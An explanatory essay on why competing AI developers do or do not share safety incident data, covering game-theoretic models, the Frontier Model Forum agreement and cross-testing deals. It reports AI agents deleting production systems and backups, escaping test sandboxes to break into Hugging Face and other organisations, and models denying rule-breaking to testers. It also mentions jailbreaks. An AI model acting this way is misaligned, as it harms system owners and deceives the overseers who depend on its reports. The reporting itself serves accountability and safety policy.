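# Incentives for Competing AI Developers to Share Safety Incident Data

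## Why a developer might keep a safety incident to itself

Incident sharing means telling others who build or oversee similar systems about a failure so that they can avoid the same one. Airlines and nuclear operators have done this for decades. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have only just started, and they compete for the same customers. A developer that has just had a bad failure knows something its rivals could use, but it usually has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. Payment, reputation, contracts and law might lead developers to share more. They might also change only what companies put in their reports, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the difference.

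Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let an AI coding tool named Kiro change a live system. Kiro is an agent, meaning it can act on a user's behalf without waiting for instructions at each step. They said it chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed the account along with a senior employee's remark that there had been at least two such outages, small but "entirely foreseeable". Amazon disputes the story. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* includes the company's reply that a user had made an error and that the presence of AI tools was a coincidence.

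Amazon wrote a postmortem, but for internal readers. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), other internal documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it, but outsiders have no way to check.

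Four months later, Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Kiro, did something similar. Running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, it deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all the backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the public incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway, the cloud provider, later recovered the data, apparently in full, and tightened its rules on deletion.

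Nobody can show that Amazon's postmortem would have prevented this, and by April the press had already reported the outline of the Kiro incident. But that outline came from unnamed employees, and the reports included a company denial. An engineer at a rival would have wanted to know what permissions the tool held, which check should have stopped the deletion, and why it didn't.

### Incidents, near misses and who hears about them

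A safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or the way people tested or ran it, caused harm or broke a safety limit. This includes events blamed on "user error", such as when engineers give an agent more power than they should have, because that is part of how they ran it. A near miss is an event that could have become a safety incident but didn't, because someone stopped it or it happened to do no harm. If an engineer had cancelled Kiro's deletion in time, there would have been a near miss instead of an outage, and developers could still have learned most of the same lesson from it.

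Public records contain few near misses because usually only the developer notices them, while actual harm is also visible to journalists and injured customers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports at the time, covers only tangible harms from systems already in use.

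Who should hear about an incident depends on the purpose of sharing it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
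|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, often before anything has gone wrong | After a qualifying incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among developers, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |

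Peer sharing means passing incident data to rival developers, directly or through a third party. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority of an incident, usually by a deadline. A company can file every report the law requires without telling its competitors anything, or warn them privately without notifying the regulator.

The Forum argues that near misses and early warning signs should mostly be shared voluntarily, because a broad duty to report would overwhelm regulators with minor events. It also warns that companies will rationally share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report. Some suspicion is fair, since the firms making these arguments would be subject to that duty, but the second argument is probably right about what a company lawyer would advise. If policymakers follow the Forum, other developers will learn of a near miss only when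 the developer that had it finds it worthwhile to share.

### What sharing costs, and who gets the benefit

Kolt and colleagues list what a developer risks by sharing incident data. An incident log can reveal commercial secrets, news of a failure can damage the company's reputation, and a written account of what went wrong can help a plaintiff in court. A developer may also take all these risks while its competitors take none. A worse effect is that a company may run fewer hard safety tests if the law makes it disclose the results. Some details are also dangerous in themselves, since a full account of how somebody got round a safeguard shows others how to do it.

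Sharing an incident mostly benefits others. The developer has already learned the lesson, so it learns nothing new by telling a rival. The rival avoids an outage, its customers keep their data, and the public is a bit safer. In return, the developer can hope that others will share too, and perhaps gets some credit for candour. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), Avin, Belfield and colleagues called this a classic collective action problem, in which every developer would gain if all shared, but each has reason to hold back, especially if it can't trust its competitors to share.

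A developer can free-ride on an incident-sharing arrangement by using what others share while sharing little itself. To discourage this, Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule: only developers that contribute information receive any. The rule shuts out a company that refuses to join, but it does much less to stop a company from joining, sharing a few harmless reports and withholding the embarrassing ones, because nobody else knows those exist.

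There is little direct evidence that AI developers keep safety incidents to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that its author calls speculative in places, collects accounts from current and former staff about unpublished safety research. One former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, while a researcher there says that most of its work on existential risk is published. The post suggests that a company might withhold safety research to look like "the only safe lab", or to be ahead when regulation tightens. It also gives more ordinary explanations, such as the time it takes to write a paper, and acknowledges that these may account for most of the unpublished work. These accounts concern research, which companies are normally proud of, so incidents are probably harder to share.

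### Why self-driving car companies withhold crash data

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why companies working on autonomous vehicles rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond the little that regulators demand, even though the tools for sharing them exist. In 2023, the researchers interviewed twelve people who work with autonomous-vehicle safety data, each from a different organisation, for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half came from the conventional car industry and half from specialised autonomous-driving organisations; three had academic affiliations.

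The usual explanations for not sharing data turned out to be weak. All the participants saw the benefits of sharing, and one said that autonomous cars around San Francisco Bay "just collect the same data over and over". Privacy law worried them less than earlier research had suggested, since most of their companies already blur faces. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy sometimes serves as an excuse. The cost of storing and moving the data was a nuisance they knew how to handle.

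Companies held back because of how much the data would reveal. A set of crash records shows which events the company has learned to treat as dangerous. One participant's team had worked out that a person lying on the ground was a good sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist, and used this to find such collisions. The records also hint at the design of the sensors and the machine-learning system, including unannounced prototypes. They show where the cars fail, and they can raise awkward questions of liability, for instance when the driver was looking at a phone.

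Safety data is also expensive to produce. One company had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling data. The participants regarded the knowledge gained from such spending as private property, even though they agreed that road safety is a public good. One said that "the data is the new gold" because whoever finds the solution first gets to market first. None of them reported using outside crash data to design their own vehicles.

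The researchers interviewed only twelve people, whom they found through personal contacts because companies guard the subject closely. They caution that people who agree to such an interview may be more open than their colleagues. The participants were mostly engineers and researchers, so the study is better evidence of what staff believe than of what executives and lawyers decide. It has no interviews from China or the global South.

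The worry about reputation and lawsuits should apply fully to AI developers. The worry about giving away the product may be weaker in some cases. An autonomous-vehicle company can't sell its cars until it has shown that they're safe, so safety knowledge is close to being the product. Language models face no such requirement, according to the forum post. The lessons also differ in form, since a crash dataset is large and revealing, whereas much of what a rival could learn from the Kiro outage would fit on a page. Some participants in the car study were more open to arrangements that reveal less, such as working with universities or training a shared model to which each company contributes without handing over its data. How much a company loses by sharing therefore depends a good deal on what it has to hand over.

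### A repeated game between two developers

In a simple model, two identical developers each have one incident per period. A developer that shares its incident loses k, which covers reputational damage, legal risk and help to a competitor, and the other developer gains b. If b is 10 and k is 6, each developer nets 4 per period when both share and 0 when neither does. Both therefore gain from mutual sharing, but in any single period each is better off by 6 if it keeps quiet, whatever the other does, so neither would share if they interacted only once.

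Repetition can rescue the exchange. Suppose each developer goes on sharing until it catches the other withholding, and then stops for good. Withholding comes to light with probability p. A payoff next period is worth d times the same payoff today, where d is below 1 because companies are impatient and because the relationship might end for other reasons. As long as both share, the whole stream of payoffs is worth

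V = (b − k) + d(b − k) + d²(b − k) + … = (b − k) / (1 − d).

With d = 0.9 that comes to 40. A developer that withholds once saves k today. With probability p it loses everything from the next period on, which is worth dV today. Sharing therefore lasts if the saving is no bigger than the expected loss:

k ≤ dp(b − k) / (1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and collecting the terms in k gives k(1 − d + dp) ≤ dpb, or

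k/b ≤ dp / (1 − d + dp).

The left side is the cost of sharing as a fraction of its benefit to the other party. The right side is the highest fraction at which sharing survives. (Withholding again and again is no better than withholding once, since the developer faces the same choice each time.)

| Chance of detection, p | Cost of sharing, k | Expected loss from withholding | k/b | Limit | Does sharing last? |
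|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.60 | 0.47 | No |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5.4 | 0.40 | 0.47 | Yes |

If every hidden incident comes out, a developer that withholds one avoids a loss of 6 but later loses 36, so no developer withholds. If only one in ten comes out, the average loss from withholding is 3.6, and the exchange collapses. If sharing loses a developer 4 instead of 6, the exchange resumes without any improvement in detection. Better detection would also restore it, even if far from perfect. With k = 6 and the loss from sharing still at 6, developers switch to sharing at p = 1/6, when one in six hidden incidents comes out.

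A developer's patience, d, matters as much as the chance of detection. If detection is certain, the limit equals d. A developer that expects one company to win the AI race within a couple of years has a low d, because it doesn't expect to need its rivals' lessons for long. If its d falls below 0.6 in this example, it will stop sharing even though it's certain to be found out.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured b or k for AI developers. Meeting the condition means only that sharing can last once it has begun. If two developers each expect the other to stay silent, both will stay silent, and neither can change that by acting alone.

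The model also leaves out a lot. Real developers aren't equal, and a market leader may have little to learn from a smaller rival. If its b is 5 and its k is 6, better detection or more patience won't make it share, because the limit never exceeds 1. With more than two developers, a withholder still collects lessons from all the others, and ending the whole exchange would punish the honest members too. Expelling only the withholder works better, but the others have to know who it is. A developer that reports nothing may be hiding an incident or may have had none, so a false suspicion could end the exchange needlessly.

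The model's most worrying omission is the variation in how large incidents are. In the favourable case, where k is 6 and detection is certain, the future of the exchange is worth 36 to a developer. If sharing an incident would reduce its payoff by 40, the developer will withhold it, even knowing it will be caught. An exchange could therefore run smoothly for years on minor bugs and fail at the first serious incident.

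### When pay rewards what is easy to count

The game treats each company as a single decision-maker, but in practice the decision falls to an executive working under a contract. A board that wants more sharing can pay the executive for it, though economists have a standard reason to be careful about doing so, called the multitask problem.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from one worker but can measure some of them better than others. In earlier models, which had a single task, the main drawback of strong incentives was that they made the worker's income depend on luck. With several tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them. In the version that yields most of their results, the worker minds only the total amount of effort, and so spends the hours on whichever tasks pay best.

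Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers would work harder on the basic skills tested, and critics feared they would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and writing and speaking skills. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own rating. A factory that pays by the piece has the same problem if nobody can easily check the quality of the pieces or how well workers look after the machines.

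They conclude that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the competing activities get harder to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage with no bonus, even when part of the job can be measured well. This is a theorem about a simplified model, and a flat wage only helps if people do decent work without a bonus. But it fits some familiar facts. For example, a franchise owner's income depends on the shop's results, while managers of identical company-owned shops get no incentive pay.

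A developer's board can count how many incident reports the company sent to its peers, and how quickly, but it can't easily tell whether they covered the worst incidents or explained them honestly. An executive who earns a bonus for sending twenty reports a quarter can get it by reporting twenty trivial bugs. If the bonus is for halving the number of recorded incidents, the executive can make the systems safer, but it is much easier to tell staff to be choosier about what they record as an incident.

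Gaming means improving a measured number without improving what it is meant to measure. Reported compliance is a broader term for figures or statements that show a commitment as met when the behaviour it was meant to change hasn't changed. Gaming is one way to produce it, but a company can also promise to share "significant" incidents, decide for itself which ones are significant, and state every year that it kept its promise. A rise in sharing after a new bonus scheme is therefore weak evidence on its own. Better evidence would be something the executive receiving the bonus doesn't control, such as an outside audit or a fall in repeat failures at other companies.

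Two remedies that boards tend to overlook also follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An employer can encourage a task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. For example, an AI company might reduce the bonus for meeting a launch date without adding one for safety. The employer can also split the job, so that the pay of the person who decides what to disclose doesn't depend on the launch.

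### Pay, reputation, contract and law

Pay can influence the person who decides whether to disclose an incident. Besides bonuses, a company can use clawbacks, contract terms that let it take back pay it has already awarded. Clawbacks suit incidents that surface late, since an executive who hid one may have collected a bonus years earlier, but they don't help with incidents that never surface.

Damage to its reputation is a large part of what a developer risks by sharing an incident, but candour can also improve its reputation when customers or other executives notice who was open and who wasn't. AI developers have relied heavily on reputation so far, both in the voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025 and when four developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems. A trusted intermediary that collects data from rivals, removes what identifies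 them and passes on the lessons can make developers more willing to share. With only a handful of leading developers, though, the others may often guess whose incident it was.

A contract can penalise developers for withholding incidents. Developers could make a joint commitment, which is a promise that several organisations make and answer for together. Kolt and colleagues suggest a bond that each developer pays at the start and gets back gradually as long as it takes part in good faith. The game can be used to estimate how large the stake would have to be. If the loss from sharing, k, is 6 and one hidden incident in ten is discovered, withholding lowers a developer's payoff by 3.6 on average, which is 2.4 less than sharing does. A penalty for discovered incidents has to make up that difference, and because it applies only one time in ten, it has to be at least 24, or four times the loss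 from sharing.

Law can change both the cost of sharing, k, and the odds of detection, p. A legal shield lowers k by protecting companies that share from lawsuits, penalties or antitrust claims. Antitrust matters here because competition law can make rivals nervous about exchanging information at all. A duty to report can raise p, provided that an inspector can check the company's reports against its internal records.

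## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

In March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models, giving AI developers a formal channel for warning one another. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what rivals could tell each other and what legal protections they needed. The agreement is limited to risks to national security and public safety, such as serious cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

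The agreement covers three categories of information. In the table below, the middle column lists the Forum's examples, and the right column shows how a member's own incident might fit.

| Category | The Forum's examples | A member's own incident that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities: flaws in a model's safety, security or intended functionality | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) | A user gets weapons advice out of the member's chatbot |
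| Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods and the traces they leave | An intruder nearly copies the member's unreleased model |
| Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with developing weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy | The member's agent breaks into another company's systems during a test |

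A member can therefore share its own failures if they fall into one of these categories, but it doesn't appear to be required to. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, and its announcement mentions no penalty for withholding, no audit, no minimum contribution and nothing like the reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues proposed. A member that doesn't disclose a bad incident seems to lose nothing under the agreement, except some goodwill if the others find out.

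Amazon is a member, but its Kiro outage probably falls outside the agreement. An engineer could argue that the deletion exposed a flaw in how the tool was meant to work, but a lawyer could answer that a 13-hour outage at a cloud business has little to do with national security, and that Amazon blames the user. Even if Amazon had shared everything, Cursor wouldn't have heard about it directly, because Cursor isn't a member and only members may see what members share. Anthropic, whose model Cursor was running, is a member.

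Many larger companies are also outside the Forum. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given by the Forum's executive director to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, puts its membership at six. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, isn't a member, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

The Forum runs a private channel for its members and sets the rules for using it. It has described only the earliest exchanges in detail. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. That probably got the warnings to the right people faster, but both companies had already decided to publish.

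### What members have exchanged

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced in its *Progress Update* that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

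The update gives no numbers or cases, so an outsider can't tell how many warnings members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or whether any member reported a failure of its own. The Forum says the exchanges helped companies improve the safety and security of their models, but doesn't name an improvement. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be just as useful to an attacker, but a yearly count of warnings sent by each member would probably reveal little that an attacker could use.

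Members would be tempted to game a count. A better figure might be the number of flaws members fixed after a warning from someone else, which the Forum could publish without describing the flaws.

### Scoring companies on an earlier promise

The Forum's members had promised to share information before they signed the agreement. In July 2023 seven companies, including all six of the Forum's current members, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards, and other trust and safety concerns. Eight more companies joined the commitments that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

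In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept their word. They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. Then they searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, including blog posts, model documentation and transparency reports, but ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for an indicator only if it had published enough to show that it did what it had promised.

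OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. The average was 53 per cent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The worst results were for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

Four of the indicators cover whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with government, whether it has a forum or mechanism for sharing, and whether that forum passes on information about risks. A company could earn all four points without telling a rival about an incident of its own. It could also miss points for information it shared in confidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not be free to reveal what they have passed to others.

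The six Forum members had the six highest scores, each at least 60 per cent. This is weak evidence that membership changes behaviour. Membership probably helps with the two indicators about a forum, but together these are worth less than seven percentage points. The members are also mostly large companies that publish a great deal, and publishing raises a company's score. The study's evidence ends three months before the members signed the sharing agreement, so it can't show whether the agreement made a difference.

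Wang and colleagues see the same weakness in the commitments themselves. The White House set up no way to monitor them, so a company could promise, change nothing and still look responsible. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, for instance in a public report after six months. The Forum published its update 11 months after the agreement, but wrote it on behalf of all six members, so readers can't tell from it whether any particular member kept its promise.

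### Copycats and embarrassments

Members have good reason to cooperate when others copy their models. A company can send a stronger model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation has legitimate uses, but Meserole warned Congress about "adversarial" distillation, which happens on an industrial scale and breaks the provider's terms of service. The copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published accounts of the problem in February 2026.

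If Anthropic tells OpenAI which accounts are copying its models and how they avoid detection, it gives away little of commercial value. The copier competes with both companies, so both gain if OpenAI blocks it. The warning isn't embarrassing either, because Anthropic is the victim. In the repeated game, suppose a developer's loss from sharing, k, falls to 1 while the other developer's benefit, b, stays at 10. If the developers are as patient as before, the exchange survives as long as about one in eighty withheld warnings is discovered, compared with one in six when k was 6. Sharing might even leave the sharer better off, making k negative, in which case the companies would share without any agreement.

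The main obstacle to sharing information about distillation seems to be legal. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

Developers have less reason to share their own failures than to share information about common adversaries. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that an OpenAI agent broke out of a test, Anthropic could repeat this to OpenAI's customers. So even if the Forum could show that its members exchanged a lot of information, this would be poor evidence that they were sharing their own incidents, because most of the information could be about common adversaries.

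### Why the AI Incident Database gets so little from companies

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, hoping that companies and governments would eventually collect and share incidents themselves. Eight years later this hasn't happened as he hoped, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) he puts much of the blame on liability law.

To win damages in a tort case, a claim for injury or loss, a plaintiff has to show a harm. An incident record describes a harm, ideally with an honest account of what caused it, and the plaintiff's lawyers may be able to demand it from the company. The companies that understand AI failures best therefore have the strongest reasons not to write them down. McGregor thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar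 lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

McGregor has spent years asking companies for this kind of data, so his view deserves some weight, but it is based on his experience, not a survey of company lawyers. He also says little about commercial secrecy, which the car researchers' interviews suggest matters too.

He notes that companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises them to gather incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This should make the company's products safer, but it won't help a rival avoid the same mistake unless the company also shares the requirements.

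McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because people already accept that sharing information about security flaws benefits everyone. That may also explain the Forum's choice of categories. Liability may matter too, since a jailbreak report describes a flaw and perhaps an attacker, rather than someone whose family can sue, such as a teenager harmed by a chatbot.

### Letting a rival look for itself

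A company that lets a competitor test its models for failures doesn't have to volunteer those failures itself. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had discussed a contract for such testing. They and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier that year, according to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, an account of the report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS.

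OpenAI and Anthropic would each have used the other's application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model, to search for vulnerabilities and hidden dangers. Neither would have kept the other's data. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 noted in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* that the draft covered only commercially available models.

Anthropic and OpenAI had tried something similar without such a contract in the summer of 2025, and each published the weaknesses it found in the other's models. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm.

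Mutual testing differs from sharing because the company with the problem doesn't decide whether anyone looks for it. Suppose OpenAI knows that a certain kind of prompt makes its model help with an attack, and keeps quiet while it works on a fix. Anthropic's testers may already have seen the same weakness in their own models and would know to try that kind of prompt. They have a commercial motive to search hard, and OpenAI can't steer them away from the weakness. In the game, testing raises p, the chance that a hidden problem comes out. If OpenAI expects Anthropic to find the flaw anyway, it loses less by reporting the flaw first.

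But many incidents never show up as flaws that a rival could find by testing a product it can query. The Kiro outage, for example, depended partly on the permissions an engineer had given the tool. OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026, in which its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, involved an unreleased model that the draft contract would have barred Anthropic from accessing.

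Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article written for investors, points out that a company testing a rival's model learns where it breaks and also collects the raw material for distillation. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent distillation. Companies worry about leaks even when the tester isn't a rival. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having staff watch independent evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

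Cross-testing also creates a legal risk. Musk suggested in July 2026 that rival developers should review each other's models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He later said that a company that released a model after a rival had flagged a problem would face "enormous" liability. This would give the company a strong reason to fix the problem, but it would also give its lawyers a strong reason to advise against the testing, since a written warning from a competitor is the sort of record that worries McGregor. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't stay voluntary, because a company that doesn't take part avoids such records.

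It isn't clear what became of the contract. SBS cited a source who didn't know whether the companies had concluded it before the July break-ins, and both companies declined to comment. Mint reported that negotiations were continuing, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that nobody had presented the agreement as complete. Ehsan repeated a claim that the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons", but he took this from the AI Daily Brief's summary of other people's reporting, so it deserves little weight. Neither company appears to have announced a signed contract since.

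In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four independent evaluators that don't compete with it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access far beyond an API, including training data, monitoring systems and, for Apollo, some unreleased models. These evaluators are much better placed than a rival to find a hidden incident. Whether other developers hear about it depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. An existing contract between a developer and an evaluator, seen by Reuters, can bar publication of confidential information without the developer's consent.

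### Voluntary sharing or enforceable terms

Meserole argues for keeping the arrangement voluntary on largely practical grounds. He told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He also wants channels to put "signal" before "volume", so that important warnings don't get lost among technical details. The narrow scope probably helped persuade six competitors to sign, since their lawyers could see in advance what kind of information would be shared. Some of them might have refused if the agreement had included fines or inspections.

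That argument fits jailbreaks and copycats well. It's much less convincing for a member's own serious failures, where a company has the most to lose by disclosing and currently risks little by staying silent. People who work on AI security also seem to want more than the existing channels. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what the field should do. Building dedicated systems for sharing information and incidents ranked second for importance, though only sixth for cost-effectiveness.

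Competition can also lead companies to back away from voluntary promises. Anthropic had pledged to halt or withhold models if it couldn't guarantee proper safety measures in advance. It retreated from this pledge in 2026, citing pressure from competitors as one reason, as Murgia recounts in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*. A developer that promised to report embarrassing incidents would face the same pressure whenever a rival didn't report its own.

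The largest developers have started to look for a firmer arrangement. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he cited airlines as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although two senators had proposed a narrow exemption for this kind of sharing. Later that month, the press reported that the three companies planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. They modeled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

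The new body would reportedly set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan didn't specify any enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without powers to inspect and punish, the authority could produce better reporting forms but still leave companies to decide whether to fill them in.

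Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November 2026, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026, a repost of an Axios article). He was arguing for audits, risk assessments and a power to block training or releases, but the point also applies to incident sharing, since a contract binds only the companies that sign it. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. His objection has some force against audits and embedded evaluators, which cost money every year, but much less against a duty to pass on serious incidents, which would cost a small company very little until it had an incident to report.

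## How four developers disclosed their agents' break-ins in 2026

When no law or contract requires a developer to report its own failures, its main incentive to do so is concern for its reputation. That incentive was tested in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' computer systems during training or testing. All four companies had signed the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement, which seems to cover this kind of incident.

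The worst case was OpenAI's. On 8 July, agents taking a cyber security test began escaping their sealed environment onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In June, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI told reporters that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

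Anthropic's models got into three organisations and, in the most serious case, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one company and changed its internal systems, according to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google's Gemini got into three companies, and another OpenAI model broke into a real website it mistook for part of a test.

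| Case | Break-in | Developer learned | Told those affected | Public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | The victim |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (reached two of the three) | 30 July | The developer |
| OpenAI: a website | May | 29 July | No date given | 4 August | The developer |
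| Meta: one company | May | Late July | No date given | 5 August | The press |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | The press |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The victim |

The May dates for Meta and for OpenAI's website case come from Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. She puts all the cases that involved one particular testing firm in May, although Anthropic, which used the same firm, dates its earliest to April. The dates give these delays:

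| Case | Break-in to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Discovery to the public learning of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| OpenAI: a website | 8 to 13 weeks | Unknown | 6 days |
| Meta | 8 to 13 weeks | Unknown | About a week |
| Google | 8 to 13 weeks | Unknown | About 7 weeks |
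| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |

Tom's Hardware reported a ten-day delay in the Hugging Face case, measured from the start of the attack to OpenAI's public statement. According to OpenAI's dates, it told Hugging Face nine days after the attack began. In most of the cases, though, the developer took much longer to notice the break-in than to announce it.

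### What prompted each disclosure

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. It knew an AI agent was responsible but not whose, and it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the same day to ask about the attack, unaware that its own agents had carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same break-in. OpenAI went public the next day. It probably couldn't have stayed anonymous for long, because law enforcement was involved and Hugging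 Face was studying its own logs.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, but it published a detailed account within a week. Of all the cases, this is the best evidence that a developer will report an embarrassing incident when nobody has caught it.

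OpenAI's disclosure of its website case is harder to interpret. The testing firm told OpenAI about the case on 29 July, and OpenAI published it on 4 August in a post that also covered incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute announced those incidents the same day. Anthropic had already named the testing firm on 30 July, so anyone following the story could guess that the firm's other clients might have had the same problem.

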